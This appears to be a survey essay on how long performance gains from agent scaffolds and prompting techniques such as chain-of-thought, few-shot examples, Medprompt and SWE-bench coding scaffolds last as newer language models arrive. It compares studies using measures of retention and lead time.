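# How long gains from agent scaffolds and prompt engineering last when new models arrive

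## Scaffolds, prompting techniques and what it means for a gain to expire

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, and the weights then stay fixed. To get better work from the model without retraining it, people can change the wording of the input and the software around the model. A *prompting technique* is a reusable way of wording the input, such as showing the model a few worked examples or telling it to reason step by step. A *scaffold* is the software around the model, made up of prompts, tools, memory, rules about which text goes into each call, and the loop that keeps calling the model until the job ends. Many engineers call it a "harness". The *underlying model* is the trained model inside the scaffold.

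Such changes can improve a model's results a great deal, and they cost little compared with a training run. But AI companies release new models every few months, and a scaffold tuned for last year's model may help this year's less, not help at all, or make its results worse. A company deciding whether to build an elaborate scaffold or wait for the next model needs to know which of these to expect. So does anyone forecasting AI systems that improve themselves by rewriting their own scaffolds, because such a system accumulates progress only if its improvements still work on later models.

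### How a model becomes an agent

A language model cannot look anything up or run anything on its own. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described the loop that most agents still use to do these things. At step *t* the model receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>* based on the context *c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*), which is the record of everything so far. The scaffold carries out the action, appends the result to the record and calls the model again. *ReAct* added one more type of action, the thought, which is free text that changes nothing in the outside world but joins the context and so influences the next step.

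For question answering, the model used a simple Wikipedia interface with three commands. "Search" returned the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" submitted an answer. On Fever, a test of checking factual claims, Google's PaLM-540B model scored 60.9% with the full ReAct loop, 58.9% with actions but no thoughts, and 56.3% with reasoning but no tools. Reasoning alone did best on HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from several articles. It scored 29.4%, against 27.4% for the full loop and 25.7% for actions alone. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the failures. With access to Wikipedia, ReAct had no failures from invented facts, which accounted for 56% of failures in the reasoning-only set-up. But ReAct's rigid format led to more reasoning errors, such as getting stuck repeating the same step. Reasoning errors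 accounted for 47% of its failures, against 16% for reasoning alone.

Researchers disagree about whether ReAct's gains come from the thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) replaced the thoughts with weaker or even irrelevant guidance in a text-based household game, and the models' scores held steady or improved. This makes it harder to predict what will survive a change of model, since a prediction needs a correct account of what the component was doing.

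Later scaffolds added several features to the loop. A model can take in only a limited amount of text per call (its *context window*), so during long jobs scaffolds summarise or drop old text, or have the model write notes to files and read them back later. "Memory" usually refers to these notes. A planning step may keep a to-do list. A reviewer is often a second call to the same model, with instructions to criticise the first call's output. A subagent is a separate session that takes on part of the job and reports back.

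### What a component supplies

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold by where each part sits: observation, context, control loop, action, stored state, and verification and governance. To judge which gains last, it seems more useful to divide a scaffold by what each part gives the model that the model would otherwise lack.

Many scaffold components compensate for a weakness in the model. Examples include a reminder to reread the task, a retry when the output is malformed, and a requirement to plan, write and test in that order. A better model might need none of these. *Absorption* happens when a newer model does unprompted what a scaffold used to make models do.

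A more capable model still has to be given information that was never in its training data, such as a company's internal documents or this morning's search results. Guo and colleagues make the general point that prompting can draw out abilities a model has but cannot supply knowledge it lacks.

Scaffolds can also give a model access to the world, such as a command line, a browser or a file system. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured the effect of this access on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. In one condition, the model saw a description of the data and had to write a complete program as text, with error messages sent back for debugging. In the other, it got a working directory and could explore the data and run code itself. Switching from the first condition to the second produced the largest effect in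 the study.

Some components mainly add computation. For example, a scaffold might run the task twenty times and take a vote, or keep the attempt that passes the most tests. Two standard scores are *pass@1*, the expected share of tasks solved in a single attempt, and *pass@k*, the share solved at least once in *k* attempts. A gain is *elicitation* if the scaffold raises pass@1 on tasks the model could already sometimes solve, and *expansion* if it lets the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

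Finally, sandboxes, permission checks and spending caps limit what the agent may do. They aren't meant to raise scores, so a gain of zero is no reason to remove them.

Real components can fit more than one of these categories. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Rodionov's general-purpose agent did worse than a specialised one, even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model. The general agent's instructions already explained how to handle resets. Moving that convention into a small script, so that the scaffold issued the reset itself, closed roughly 34–60% of the gap. The script supplied no new information or tool, so it seems to have compensated for a model that had the instructions but did not reliably follow them. Rodionov cautions, though, that his experiments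 do not separate the effect of better procedure from that of extra or differently used computation.

### Measuring whether a gain lasts

A *scaffold gain* is a model's score with the scaffold minus its score with a stated simple baseline. *Retention* is the share of that gain that remains when a newer model uses the same scaffold. *Lead time* is how long it takes for a newer model with the simple baseline to match the older model with the scaffold.

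Suppose a scaffold raises an old model's score on a test from 40% to 60%, and a new model's score from 80% to 84%. How much the gain has shrunk depends on how it is calculated.

| Measure (invented figures) | Old model | New model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Share of errors removed | 33% | 20% | 60% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.27 | about 34% |

The old model failed 60% of the tasks, and the scaffold fixed a third of those failures. The new model failed 20%, and the scaffold fixed a fifth of those. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds across the benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, use log-odds because a step from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger improvement in ability than a one-point step in the middle of the range.

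The scaffold has partly expired on every measure, but the loss ranges from 40% to 80% of the original gain depending on the measure. A gain in points can also shrink when the scaffold works as well as before, because a stronger model has fewer failures left to fix (the ceiling problem). If the scaffold had again fixed a third of the failures, the new model would have gained 6.7 points, which is 33% of the original gain. In an extreme case, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports an automatically built scaffold that raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to a perfect 1.00 on BigToM, a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Any newer model that scores higher than GPT-5.4-mini without the scaffold must gain fewer points from it, however good the scaffold remains.

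The problem shows up in real scores too. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected results from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, and compared several scaffolds with a deliberately bare one called mini-SWE-agent. An entry listed as "Tools" added 10.40 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 52.80%, then 7.47 points to Claude 4 Sonnet's 64.93%. It retained 72% of its gain measured in points, but 97% measured by the share of errors removed. For OpenHands, a fuller agent scaffold, the gain fell from 13.60 points to 5.47, a retention of 40% in points and 54% in the share of errors removed. The OpenHands gain shrank on both measures, but it is hard to say that the "Tools" gain changed.

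None of the three measures is neutral. Counting errors treats all errors as alike, though those a better model still makes are presumably harder. It makes sense to report more than one measure and to trust a decline that appears in all of them.

The baseline matters at least as much. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to a general-purpose scaffold that already had tools. Many of the same scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline with no tool calls. Differences in computation can also skew the comparison. In the ReAct experiments, sampling 21 chains of reasoning and taking the majority answer raised the reasoning-only score on HotpotQA from 29.4% to 33.4%, above ReAct's 27.4%. A scaffold that makes twenty model calls should therefore be compared with a baseline that is allowed the same number.

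A scaffold's gain can also rise before it falls as models improve. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) found that scaffolds added 4.4 points on software tasks for the weak Qwen3-32B, 19.3 for the middling Qwen3-235B and 2.6 for the strong Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate set of tasks, weak models often failed to invoke the scaffold's procedures or to stick to them. Retention would be over 400% going from the weak model to the middling one but about 13% going from the middling one to Opus, so it depends heavily on which pair of models is compared.

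A net score also doesn't show which tasks changed. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds around GPT-4o on 300 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, but 184 were solved by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five. A scaffold with zero retention may still help on some tasks and hurt on others.

Lead time answers a separate question. In the invented example the new model scores 80% with the simple baseline, well above the old model's 60% with the scaffold, so the lead is over by the day the new model comes out. The scaffold is still worth four points on the new model. Someone deciding whether to build it last year cares about the lead time, and someone deciding whether to delete it today cares about retention. (A related measure, compute-equivalent gain, restates an improvement as the extra training computation that would have bought it.)

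When the model changes, a component may stay useful, become redundant, become harmful or become more useful. Researchers can test this with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component, or adds one to a bare system, and measures what changes. Hu and colleagues tested context compression this way, which shortens the record of a long job. On ProgramBench, where the agent writes whole programs from scratch, compression lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.86 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 3.85, because it removed details that the agent needed later. Hu and colleagues did not run the ablation on older models, so compression may have lowered their scores on this task too. Brilliantov and colleagues report results that suggest a component can become more useful. Preview releases of the DeepSeek V4 models gained almost nothing from direct access to files and code execution, whereas the final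 releases, built on comparable base models with much more training as coding agents, clearly benefited.

### The bitter lesson

The usual argument for expecting scaffolds to expire comes from a short essay that predates them. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over seventy years of AI research. The cost of computation had fallen exponentially throughout, he observed, yet most researchers worked as if the amount available to them were constant. His argument has four premises, all historical:

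1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run it plateaus, and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, and leave out what people have already discovered. His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a program using deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had encoded human understanding of the game.

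The same argument applies to scaffolds. A developer who writes "first make a plan, then write the code, then have a reviewer check it" is building in a human idea of how to work, which helps now. A later model will have learned a better way from more training, and the fixed procedure will then be redundant or will hold the model to a worse routine. Brilliantov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to explain their own results, and some builders of commercial agents cite Sutton when they simplify their scaffolds.

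The analogy is loose. In Sutton's cases, the hand-built and general approaches mostly competed for the same researchers' time, while a scaffold sits on top of a learned model and a developer can delete it in an afternoon. His premises also concern domain knowledge, so they don't rule out giving a model a command line or a customer's records. According to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), the lesson applies most strongly where training data is abundant, as with building an ordinary web application, and imposed structure keeps its value for novel, high-level work.

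A more direct reply uses Sutton's own premises. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit. A scaffold that generates many candidate solutions, tests them and develops the best ones is a form of search. It contains little human knowledge of the task, and it can use more computation as computation gets cheaper. On this view, the bitter lesson counts against hand-written procedures but supports this kind of scaffold. *ReCreate* extends the argument to the design of scaffolds, arguing that developers should optimise them automatically because hand-designed ones cap performance.

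The reply seems right, but it does not establish that the scaffold has to direct the search. Brilliantov and colleagues gave agents 24 hours per task and compared four ways for the scaffold to do so, from independent attempts to a rule that balances new ideas against promising old ones. No pair differed significantly; the widest gap was 2.71 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to +6.60. A single long session, in which the model chose what to try next, won medals at a higher rate than any of the four. Every condition had the same 24 hours, so the experiment is evidence about whether the scaffold or the model should direct the search, but not about whether more search helps. The agents also had trouble choosing which submission to enter, which more sampling does not fix. With independent attempts, the submission the agent picked fell 6.8 percentile points short of the best one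 it had produced.

Stated loosely, the bitter-lesson argument is hard to refute. "In the long run" carries no date, and a defender can relabel any component that survives as a general method. It becomes testable once someone sorts the components beforehand and names the models. It then makes at least these predictions:

- Components that compensate for a weakness lose retention from one model generation to the next, in errors removed and log-odds as well as in points. Gains that hold steady or grow with capability would count against it.
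- New models with a simple baseline overtake older models with elaborate scaffolds. A specialised system that stayed ahead through several generations would be a counterexample.
- Old procedures left in place eventually do harm. If they only ever became redundant, Sutton's third premise would carry over in a weaker form.
- Components that spend computation on search keep paying as the budget grows, while a baseline with the same budget does not catch up. This one belongs to the reply from search, and it fails if newer models search just as well unaided.

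Some evidence already contradicts the first prediction. Starace (2026) preregistered it in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* and found the opposite on harder tasks. Hu and colleagues found that gains shrank on bug fixing, as predicted, but on their two more open-ended benchmarks the stronger models were the ones that could use the complex scaffold. They suspect that part of the difference comes from training, because developers have paid so much attention to bug fixing that recent models may have been trained specifically on such tasks. Those models would then need less help with bug fixing even if their general ability had not improved.

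## Chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting from GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting have the longest record of any prompting techniques because researchers have kept testing them on new models since the early 2020s. They need no tools or control loop, so they are the simplest cases for studying how a gain shrinks. Much of the record covers models from 2023 and 2024 that their developers have since replaced several times.

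### What the techniques gave early models

*Few-shot prompting* puts a few solved examples before the question. A *zero-shot* prompt has no examples. Few-shot prompting became well known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text. If a prompt contains three questions with one-word answers and then a fourth question, the most likely continuation is another one-word answer. So the examples show the model which task to do and what an answer should look like.

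*Chain-of-thought prompting* gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022, using few-shot examples whose answers included these steps. Kojima and colleagues found in the same year that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could elicit the steps without examples. The term therefore covers both asking for steps and showing examples of them, and the usefulness of these two methods has changed differently with newer models.

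The steps help because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A model that opens with its answer has to get it right before any of the working exists. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, show this happening to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The problem mixes 15 litres of a drink that is three-fifths water with 9 litres of one that is two-thirds water, and asks how much water results. Llama began with "16 liters". It then worked out 6 + 9 = 15 correctly, carried on past that result, and ended up defending the 16. Mathstral-7B, a model that Mistral trained for mathematics, got the same bare question, wrote out numbered steps and arrived at 15. (Pushkin and colleagues chose the problem to show the contrast. Llama sometimes writes good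 steps unprompted too.)

### Models that write the steps unasked

Developers trained models to reason step by step in two ways. They added many worked solutions to the training data for ordinary chat models, which then tended to show their working by default. They also built *reasoning models*, which *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) traces to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the text that led to correct answers becomes more likely. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early example released in September 2024, writes a long chain of reasoning that the user doesn't see, and then replies. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the much newer GPT-5.5 in the same terms.

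If models now learn to reason step by step in training, asking them to do so should add little. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times with each of three prompts. One told the model to answer directly without explanation or thinking, another told it to think step by step, and the third gave no instruction either way.

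Among models without reasoning training, asking for steps beat the direct-answer prompt by 13.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4% on GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. But when Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction, many models wrote out steps anyway, and asking those models for steps had little effect. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from forbidding steps in the baseline. Asking for steps also had mixed effects on reliability. The share of questions a model got right in all 25 trials rose by 10.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, because longer answers varied more and were sometimes wrong on questions that were otherwise easy for the model.

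Asking reasoning models to think step by step improved performance by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20–80% longer. The two Gemini Flash models are the study's closest match to an old model and its successor, and the gain of 13.5% on the older one became a small loss on the newer one. One likely reason is that a reasoning model told to answer directly may not show its steps but can still reason privately before it replies, so the baseline now includes the technique.

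These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the test used only one multiple-choice benchmark. But it repeated each question 25 times, which makes this evidence stronger than most in this area.

### When worked examples get in the way

Pushkin and colleagues tested asking a model for reasoning steps separately from showing it examples that contain them. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, picked the examples at random and averaged ten runs. The paper appeared in August 2026, but its three models all date from 2024.

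| GSM8K accuracy | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Best with human-written examples | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Best with examples the model wrote itself | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

The phrase still helped all three models. It added 14.1 points for Llama and 2.3 each for Mathstral and Qwen. It also removed a larger share of Llama's errors (43%) than of Mathstral's (14%) or Qwen's (20%). Human-written examples helped Llama less than the phrase did, and they lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points.

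Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example shows the model how to reason, but it also pulls the model towards someone else's style and answer format. A model that reasons poorly gains more from the guidance than it loses to the distraction, while one that already reasons well is only distracted. The last row of the table supports this account, since examples in the model's own style did far less damage. Mathstral scored 83.6% with sixteen examples it had written without being prompted for steps, practically the same as with no examples.

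Few-shot chain-of-thought was long the standard way to report a new model's maths score, and Mistral reported 77.1% for Mathstral. Someone who compared a new scaffold with that figure could claim a gain of 6.7 points just by leaving out the examples.

However, the comparison covers three models of similar age rather than one model family over time, so it shows only that specialised models need the examples less.

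### Medprompt and its sequel

A team at Microsoft tested the same set of techniques on successive models. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues combined few-shot examples, chain-of-thought and voting into a pipeline called Medprompt and applied it to GPT-4 on medical exam questions.

In preparation, GPT-4 writes an explanation and an answer for every question in a training set. The pipeline throws out each question that GPT-4 got wrong, on the grounds that the reasoning behind a wrong answer can't be trusted. When a test question arrives, the pipeline:

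1. turns the question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together;
2. finds the five training questions with the closest embeddings;
3. puts these five, with GPT-4's explanations, ahead of the test question;
4. runs the resulting prompt five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes the most common answer.

The shuffling is there because GPT-4 had some tendency to favour certain positions in a list of options.

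On MedQA, which has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%. When the researchers added Medprompt's techniques one at a time, chain-of-thought raised the score by 3.4 points, few-shot examples by 2.2 and the shuffled vote by 2.2. They warn that the techniques interact, so the gain from each would have been different in another order. They also kept a fifth of each dataset hidden until the end to check that they hadn't tuned the prompts to the test. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the others.

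Medprompt's lead on MedQA lasted about ten months after that paper, until OpenAI released o1-preview. In *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview scored 96.0% on the test with a plain zero-shot prompt. Memorised exam questions probably don't explain the result, because the model also scored 98.2% on Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, which became public after its training data ended. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 92.7% on that exam. The older system kept one lead, on a set of clinical-knowledge questions, where it scored 95.8% and o1-preview scored 93.6%.

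The team then tried the components separately on o1-preview, with three runs for each test:

- Five fixed examples lowered the MedQA score significantly. Across all the benchmarks, examples gave inconsistent results and hurt on average.
- A tailored prompt that described the task in more detail helped slightly.
- Voting over several runs with shuffled options helped on every benchmark.

Chain-of-thought prompting had been the most valuable component on GPT-4. On o1-preview it was redundant, and OpenAI advised against it. Voting still helped, which fits the distinction between components that make up for a model's weakness and those that add computation. However, a vote over five runs costs five times as much as a single run.

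Medprompt still worked on GPT-4o, which was newer than GPT-4 Turbo but had no reasoning training. It raised GPT-4o's MedQA score from 84.4% to roughly 92%. That removes about half of the errors, as Medprompt had done on the earlier model, although the two baselines differ in whether they include examples. The gain survived one ordinary upgrade and mostly vanished with reasoning training. If that pattern is general, a technique's age is a poor guide to how long it will last, which depends more on whether developers start training models to do what the technique helps them do.

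Medprompt was still the better choice for someone with $50 to spend after o1-preview came out. At October 2024 prices, running the whole MedQA test cost about $5 with GPT-4o and a few examples (88% correct), $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92%), and $500 with a five-run vote on o1-preview (96%). Because MedQA contains some mislabelled and ambiguous questions, 96% may be so close to the highest achievable score that no technique could show a further benefit.

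### Five techniques on three pairs of models

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) is the most direct test of how prompting techniques age. The researchers asked models to write Python functions from open-source projects, given a description of each, and ran the projects' tests on the output. Each model made three runs. The researchers excluded 23 of the 218 tasks because at least one response contained no extractable code or reached the length limit, which left 195.

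Zero-shot prompting was the baseline. Few-shot prompts added two examples of inputs and outputs. For chain-of-thought, the researchers asked the model for a careful step-by-step explanation. *Contrastive* chain-of-thought added two good worked examples and two bad ones to that request. The researchers made the bad examples by shuffling names and numbers within a correct explanation. For the fifth technique, an adapted "program-of-thought", they asked the model to express its reasoning as code.

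The table gives the change in the number of tasks solved relative to zero-shot, averaged over the three runs.

| Model | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Contrastive | Program-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +10.2% | −1.2% | +8.2% | −7.3% |
| GPT-4o | +2.8% | −2.0% | +9.3% | −3.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | −5.5% | −3.2% | −5.1% | +0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.4% | −1.3% | +6.4% | −1.7% |
| Mistral-7B | +11.0% | +10.0% | +6.6% | +7.9% |
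| Mistral-Large | +11.8% | −3.8% | +12.2% | −4.2% |

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, examples raised the number of solved tasks from 82 to 91 in each of the first two runs and from 81 to 88 in the third, an average gain of 10.2%. For GPT-4o, the counts rose from 84 to 88, 83 to 85 and 81 to 82, an average gain of 2.8%. GPT-4o therefore retained about 28% of the gain, whether measured in percentage points, errors removed or log-odds. The three measures agree because both models solved about 42% of the tasks without examples, so neither was near the ceiling.

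The two Qwen models showed the opposite pattern, with examples hurting Qwen2 in all three runs and helping Qwen2.5 in two of three. A technique can evidently become useful when a model improves, perhaps because the older model was too weak to learn from examples without being confused by them. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that Qwen's instruction training was less extensive than OpenAI's, which would leave more room for prompts to help. They conclude that a technique's usefulness changes differently across model families as new versions arrive.

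It is unclear how far these numbers can be trusted. The Qwen reversal is a change from an average loss of four tasks to an average gain of fewer than two, out of 195. The standard error of a single score is about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than most of the effects. Comparing prompts on the same tasks is more precise than this suggests, but Rudyk and colleagues report no significance tests. In the Mistral pair, the newer model has about 123 billion weights and the older one 7 billion, so the comparison can't show whether size or newer training made chain-of-thought stop helping.

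The GPT result also conflicts with an earlier measurement. The study partly replicates one from 2025 by Khojah and colleagues, which also tested few-shot prompts on GPT-4o. On the same 195 tasks, examples raised GPT-4o's score by 3.9 points in the earlier study, from 47.7% to 51.6%, but Rudyk and colleagues found a gain of only 1.3 points with nominally the same model. The gain for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 4.3 points, so with the earlier study's GPT-4o figures, the benefit of few-shot prompting would have shrunk by only 0.4 points between the two models.

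GPT-3.5-Turbo with examples solved 90 tasks on average, which is also odd because GPT-4o averaged only 85 with examples and 83 without. Many functions in this benchmark call other code in the same project. A model that can't see that code has to guess at it, and a better model may not guess much better. If so, the benchmark is poorly suited to detecting improvements in the models, and its results are weaker evidence about tasks where the prompt contains everything needed.

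The contrastive results are also evidence against the simple explanation that newer models have absorbed what good examples teach. Contrastive prompts contain good examples alongside wrong explanations, yet their gain held up on GPT-4o and grew within the Qwen and Mistral pairs. Rudyk and colleagues think the wrong explanations supply information the model doesn't otherwise have. That is possible, but the wrong explanations are only scrambled versions of right ones, and it isn't obvious what a model would learn from them.

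All six models predate 2025. The researchers used only models whose training data ended before the benchmark came out, which protects against memorised answers but prevents them from testing current models.

### Wording and feedback

Prompting techniques for code often include a loop that runs the program and reports errors. In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran several such methods from the GPT-3.5 era with two newer models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, the latter a smaller reasoning model from the o1 series. In AgentCoder, one model call writes tests, another writes the program, and the scaffold runs the tests and returns the failures. LDB splits a program into blocks and shows the model each variable's value after each block. The scores below are pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, averaged over three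 runs.

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| Chain-of-thought | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| AgentCoder | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| AgentCoder without test feedback | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| LDB | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| LDB without test feedback | 91.5% | 94.4% |

Chain-of-thought had almost no effect on either model. OpenAI did not let o1-mini reveal its reasoning, so Wang and colleagues pasted in reasoning from GPT-4o. AgentCoder and LDB helped, but without the feedback loop AgentCoder fell below the zero-shot baseline on both models and LDB kept only a small part of its gain. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains came from the information produced by running the code and that the wording of the prompts hardly mattered. However, their ablation removed the feedback and the repeated attempts together, so some of the gain may have come from the repeated attempts alone.

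The gains look smaller on o1-mini, but it failed only about ten problems to begin with. AgentCoder removed 61% of GPT-4o's errors and 20% of o1-mini's. LDB removed nearly the same share for both models, 43% for GPT-4o and 39% for o1-mini.

Some techniques that had helped GPT-4o made o1-mini worse. In one task, the models wrote one-sentence summaries of code, and another language model graded them from 1 to 5. Having GPT-4o criticise and correct its own summaries raised its average grade from 3.71 to 4.46 on Python. The same procedure lowered o1-mini's grade from 4.12 to 3.71. On Java, GPT-4o's grade rose from 4.14 to 4.42 and o1-mini's fell from 4.23 to 3.76. The self-review gave the models no new information, and o1-mini had presumably already applied its own judgement in its private reasoning.

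### Developers revise their own advice

Model makers have changed their instructions to users. OpenAI tells developers to avoid the phrase "think step by step" with its o-series reasoning models because they already work that way, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* says its reasoning models and GPT models "require different prompts". According to OpenAI, the reasoning models do better with brief, high-level guidance, while the GPT models often benefit from very precise instructions.

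In its guide to Gemini 3, Google recommends concise prompts and warns that the model may over-analyse elaborate techniques meant for older models, as Tom's Guide reported. Google also strongly recommends leaving *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the output is, at its default of 1.0. Developers have often lowered it for tasks with one right answer, and Rudyk and colleagues set it to 0.2 for code, but on Gemini 3 lowering it can cause looping or worse results.

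The clearest case on 2026 models comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, had grown long. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company had cut more than 80% of it for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". According to i-SCOOP, the deleted text included flat bans, such as an instruction to write no comments by default. Newer models can judge from the surrounding code whether a comment is needed.

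This is a company's account of its own product, without published scores. It shows that the new models don't need the text, but not how much the text helped the old ones. Average scores are also a poor test for some of these rules. i-SCOOP notes that early versions had strong restrictions partly to prevent rare disasters such as deleted files. An evaluation could easily miss a disaster that happens once in several thousand sessions.

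Independent tests of few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting on 2026 models are scarce. The two studies from August 2026 both used models about two years old, so the evidence on current models comes mostly from developers' own reports and recommendations. Developers have run more tests than anyone else, but they also like to present each new model as easier to use than the last.

Model developers still publish prompting guides, though. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now covers sixteen Claude models and opens with how individual models behave differently. An earlier edition ended with advice on moving prompts from previous generations and pointed to a separate page of prompt and scaffold changes for Fable 5. Prompt writers seem to have less work to do per model, but they have to repeat it for each one.

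### What a prompt still has to contain

Even a better model can't work out the desired output format by itself. Wang and colleagues had models translate Python functions into Java and ran tests on the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0 and o1-mini 0.085 with a zero-shot prompt, but 0.776 and 0.803 with a single example. The models could already translate the code, but without an example they tended to return a complete Java class where the tests expected only a function. For translation from Java to Python, the example made almost no difference.

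The example therefore didn't help these models translate, but it was essential for showing them what to submit. This kind of gain should persist with stronger models, since the requirement exists only in the test program. One clear sentence might have worked as well as the example, but Wang and colleagues didn't try that. They advise users of reasoning models to specify format and content precisely, because those models' answers tend to be longer and more varied. Pushkin and colleagues found the same issue with GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 reasoned well but usually didn't give its answer in the dataset's format. With one example, it scored 3.0% when a simple rule looked for the answer in that format, and 86.9% when a second prompt asked for the final number.

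Accurate information about the task also remains useful. In the coding study by Khojah and colleagues, few-shot examples and function signatures had the clearest effect on correctness. A signature lists a function's name and arguments, and a model can't deduce the names that the project's developers chose. False information can harm a reasoning model's performance more than an ordinary model's. UniTrans, a code translation method, has the model write tests and then repairs the translated program until it passes them. On Python-to-Java translation, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.776 with one example to 0.817 with UniTrans, while o1-mini's fell from 0.803 to 0.682. Wang and colleagues checked the generated tests by hand and found that some misrepresented the original code.

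There is less experimental evidence on stating success criteria, such as who will read the answer, what counts as finished, or whether speed or thoroughness matters more. Google's *Prompt design strategies* still begins by recommending clear and specific instructions. Telling a reasoning model how much thought a question deserved still helped after telling it how to think had stopped helping. Nori and colleagues found in 2024 that o1-preview produced far more reasoning and scored higher when the prompt said to take as much time as needed than when it described an emergency and asked for speed.

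## Coding scaffolds on SWE-bench as models improved

Many teams have run different scaffolds on SWE-bench since 2024, so it offers a long public record of scaffold scores. The benchmark contains 2,294 real issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Most comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

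### The task and three ways to attempt it

For each issue, the system receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the developers fixed it. It has to produce a *patch*, a list of lines to add and remove. The benchmark then runs tests that the system has not seen. Some failed before the developers' fix and must now pass, and others passed before and must still pass. The attempt fails if any of these tests fails.

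*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need an interface built for them. On an ordinary command line, models of that period would rerun a failed command unchanged, assume that a command with no output had never run, and get the whitespace in their edits wrong. SWE-agent therefore offered special commands for searching the project, viewing and editing files, and running tests. At each turn, the scaffold ran the command the model chose and returned the result in a form designed for the model. The system solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, far more than earlier systems that could not interact with the code.

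*Agentless* (2024) questioned whether the model should be choosing its next step at all. Its scaffold always goes through the same three stages:

1. *Localisation*: the model narrows the project down to the places that probably need changing.
2. *Repair*: the model writes patches for those places.
3. *Validation*: the scaffold tests the patches and selects one to submit.

Agentless, a fixed pipeline, solved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench that is cheaper to run, for $0.70 an issue. That was the best result of any open-source system at the time, and OpenAI used Agentless to report the coding scores of GPT-4o and o1.

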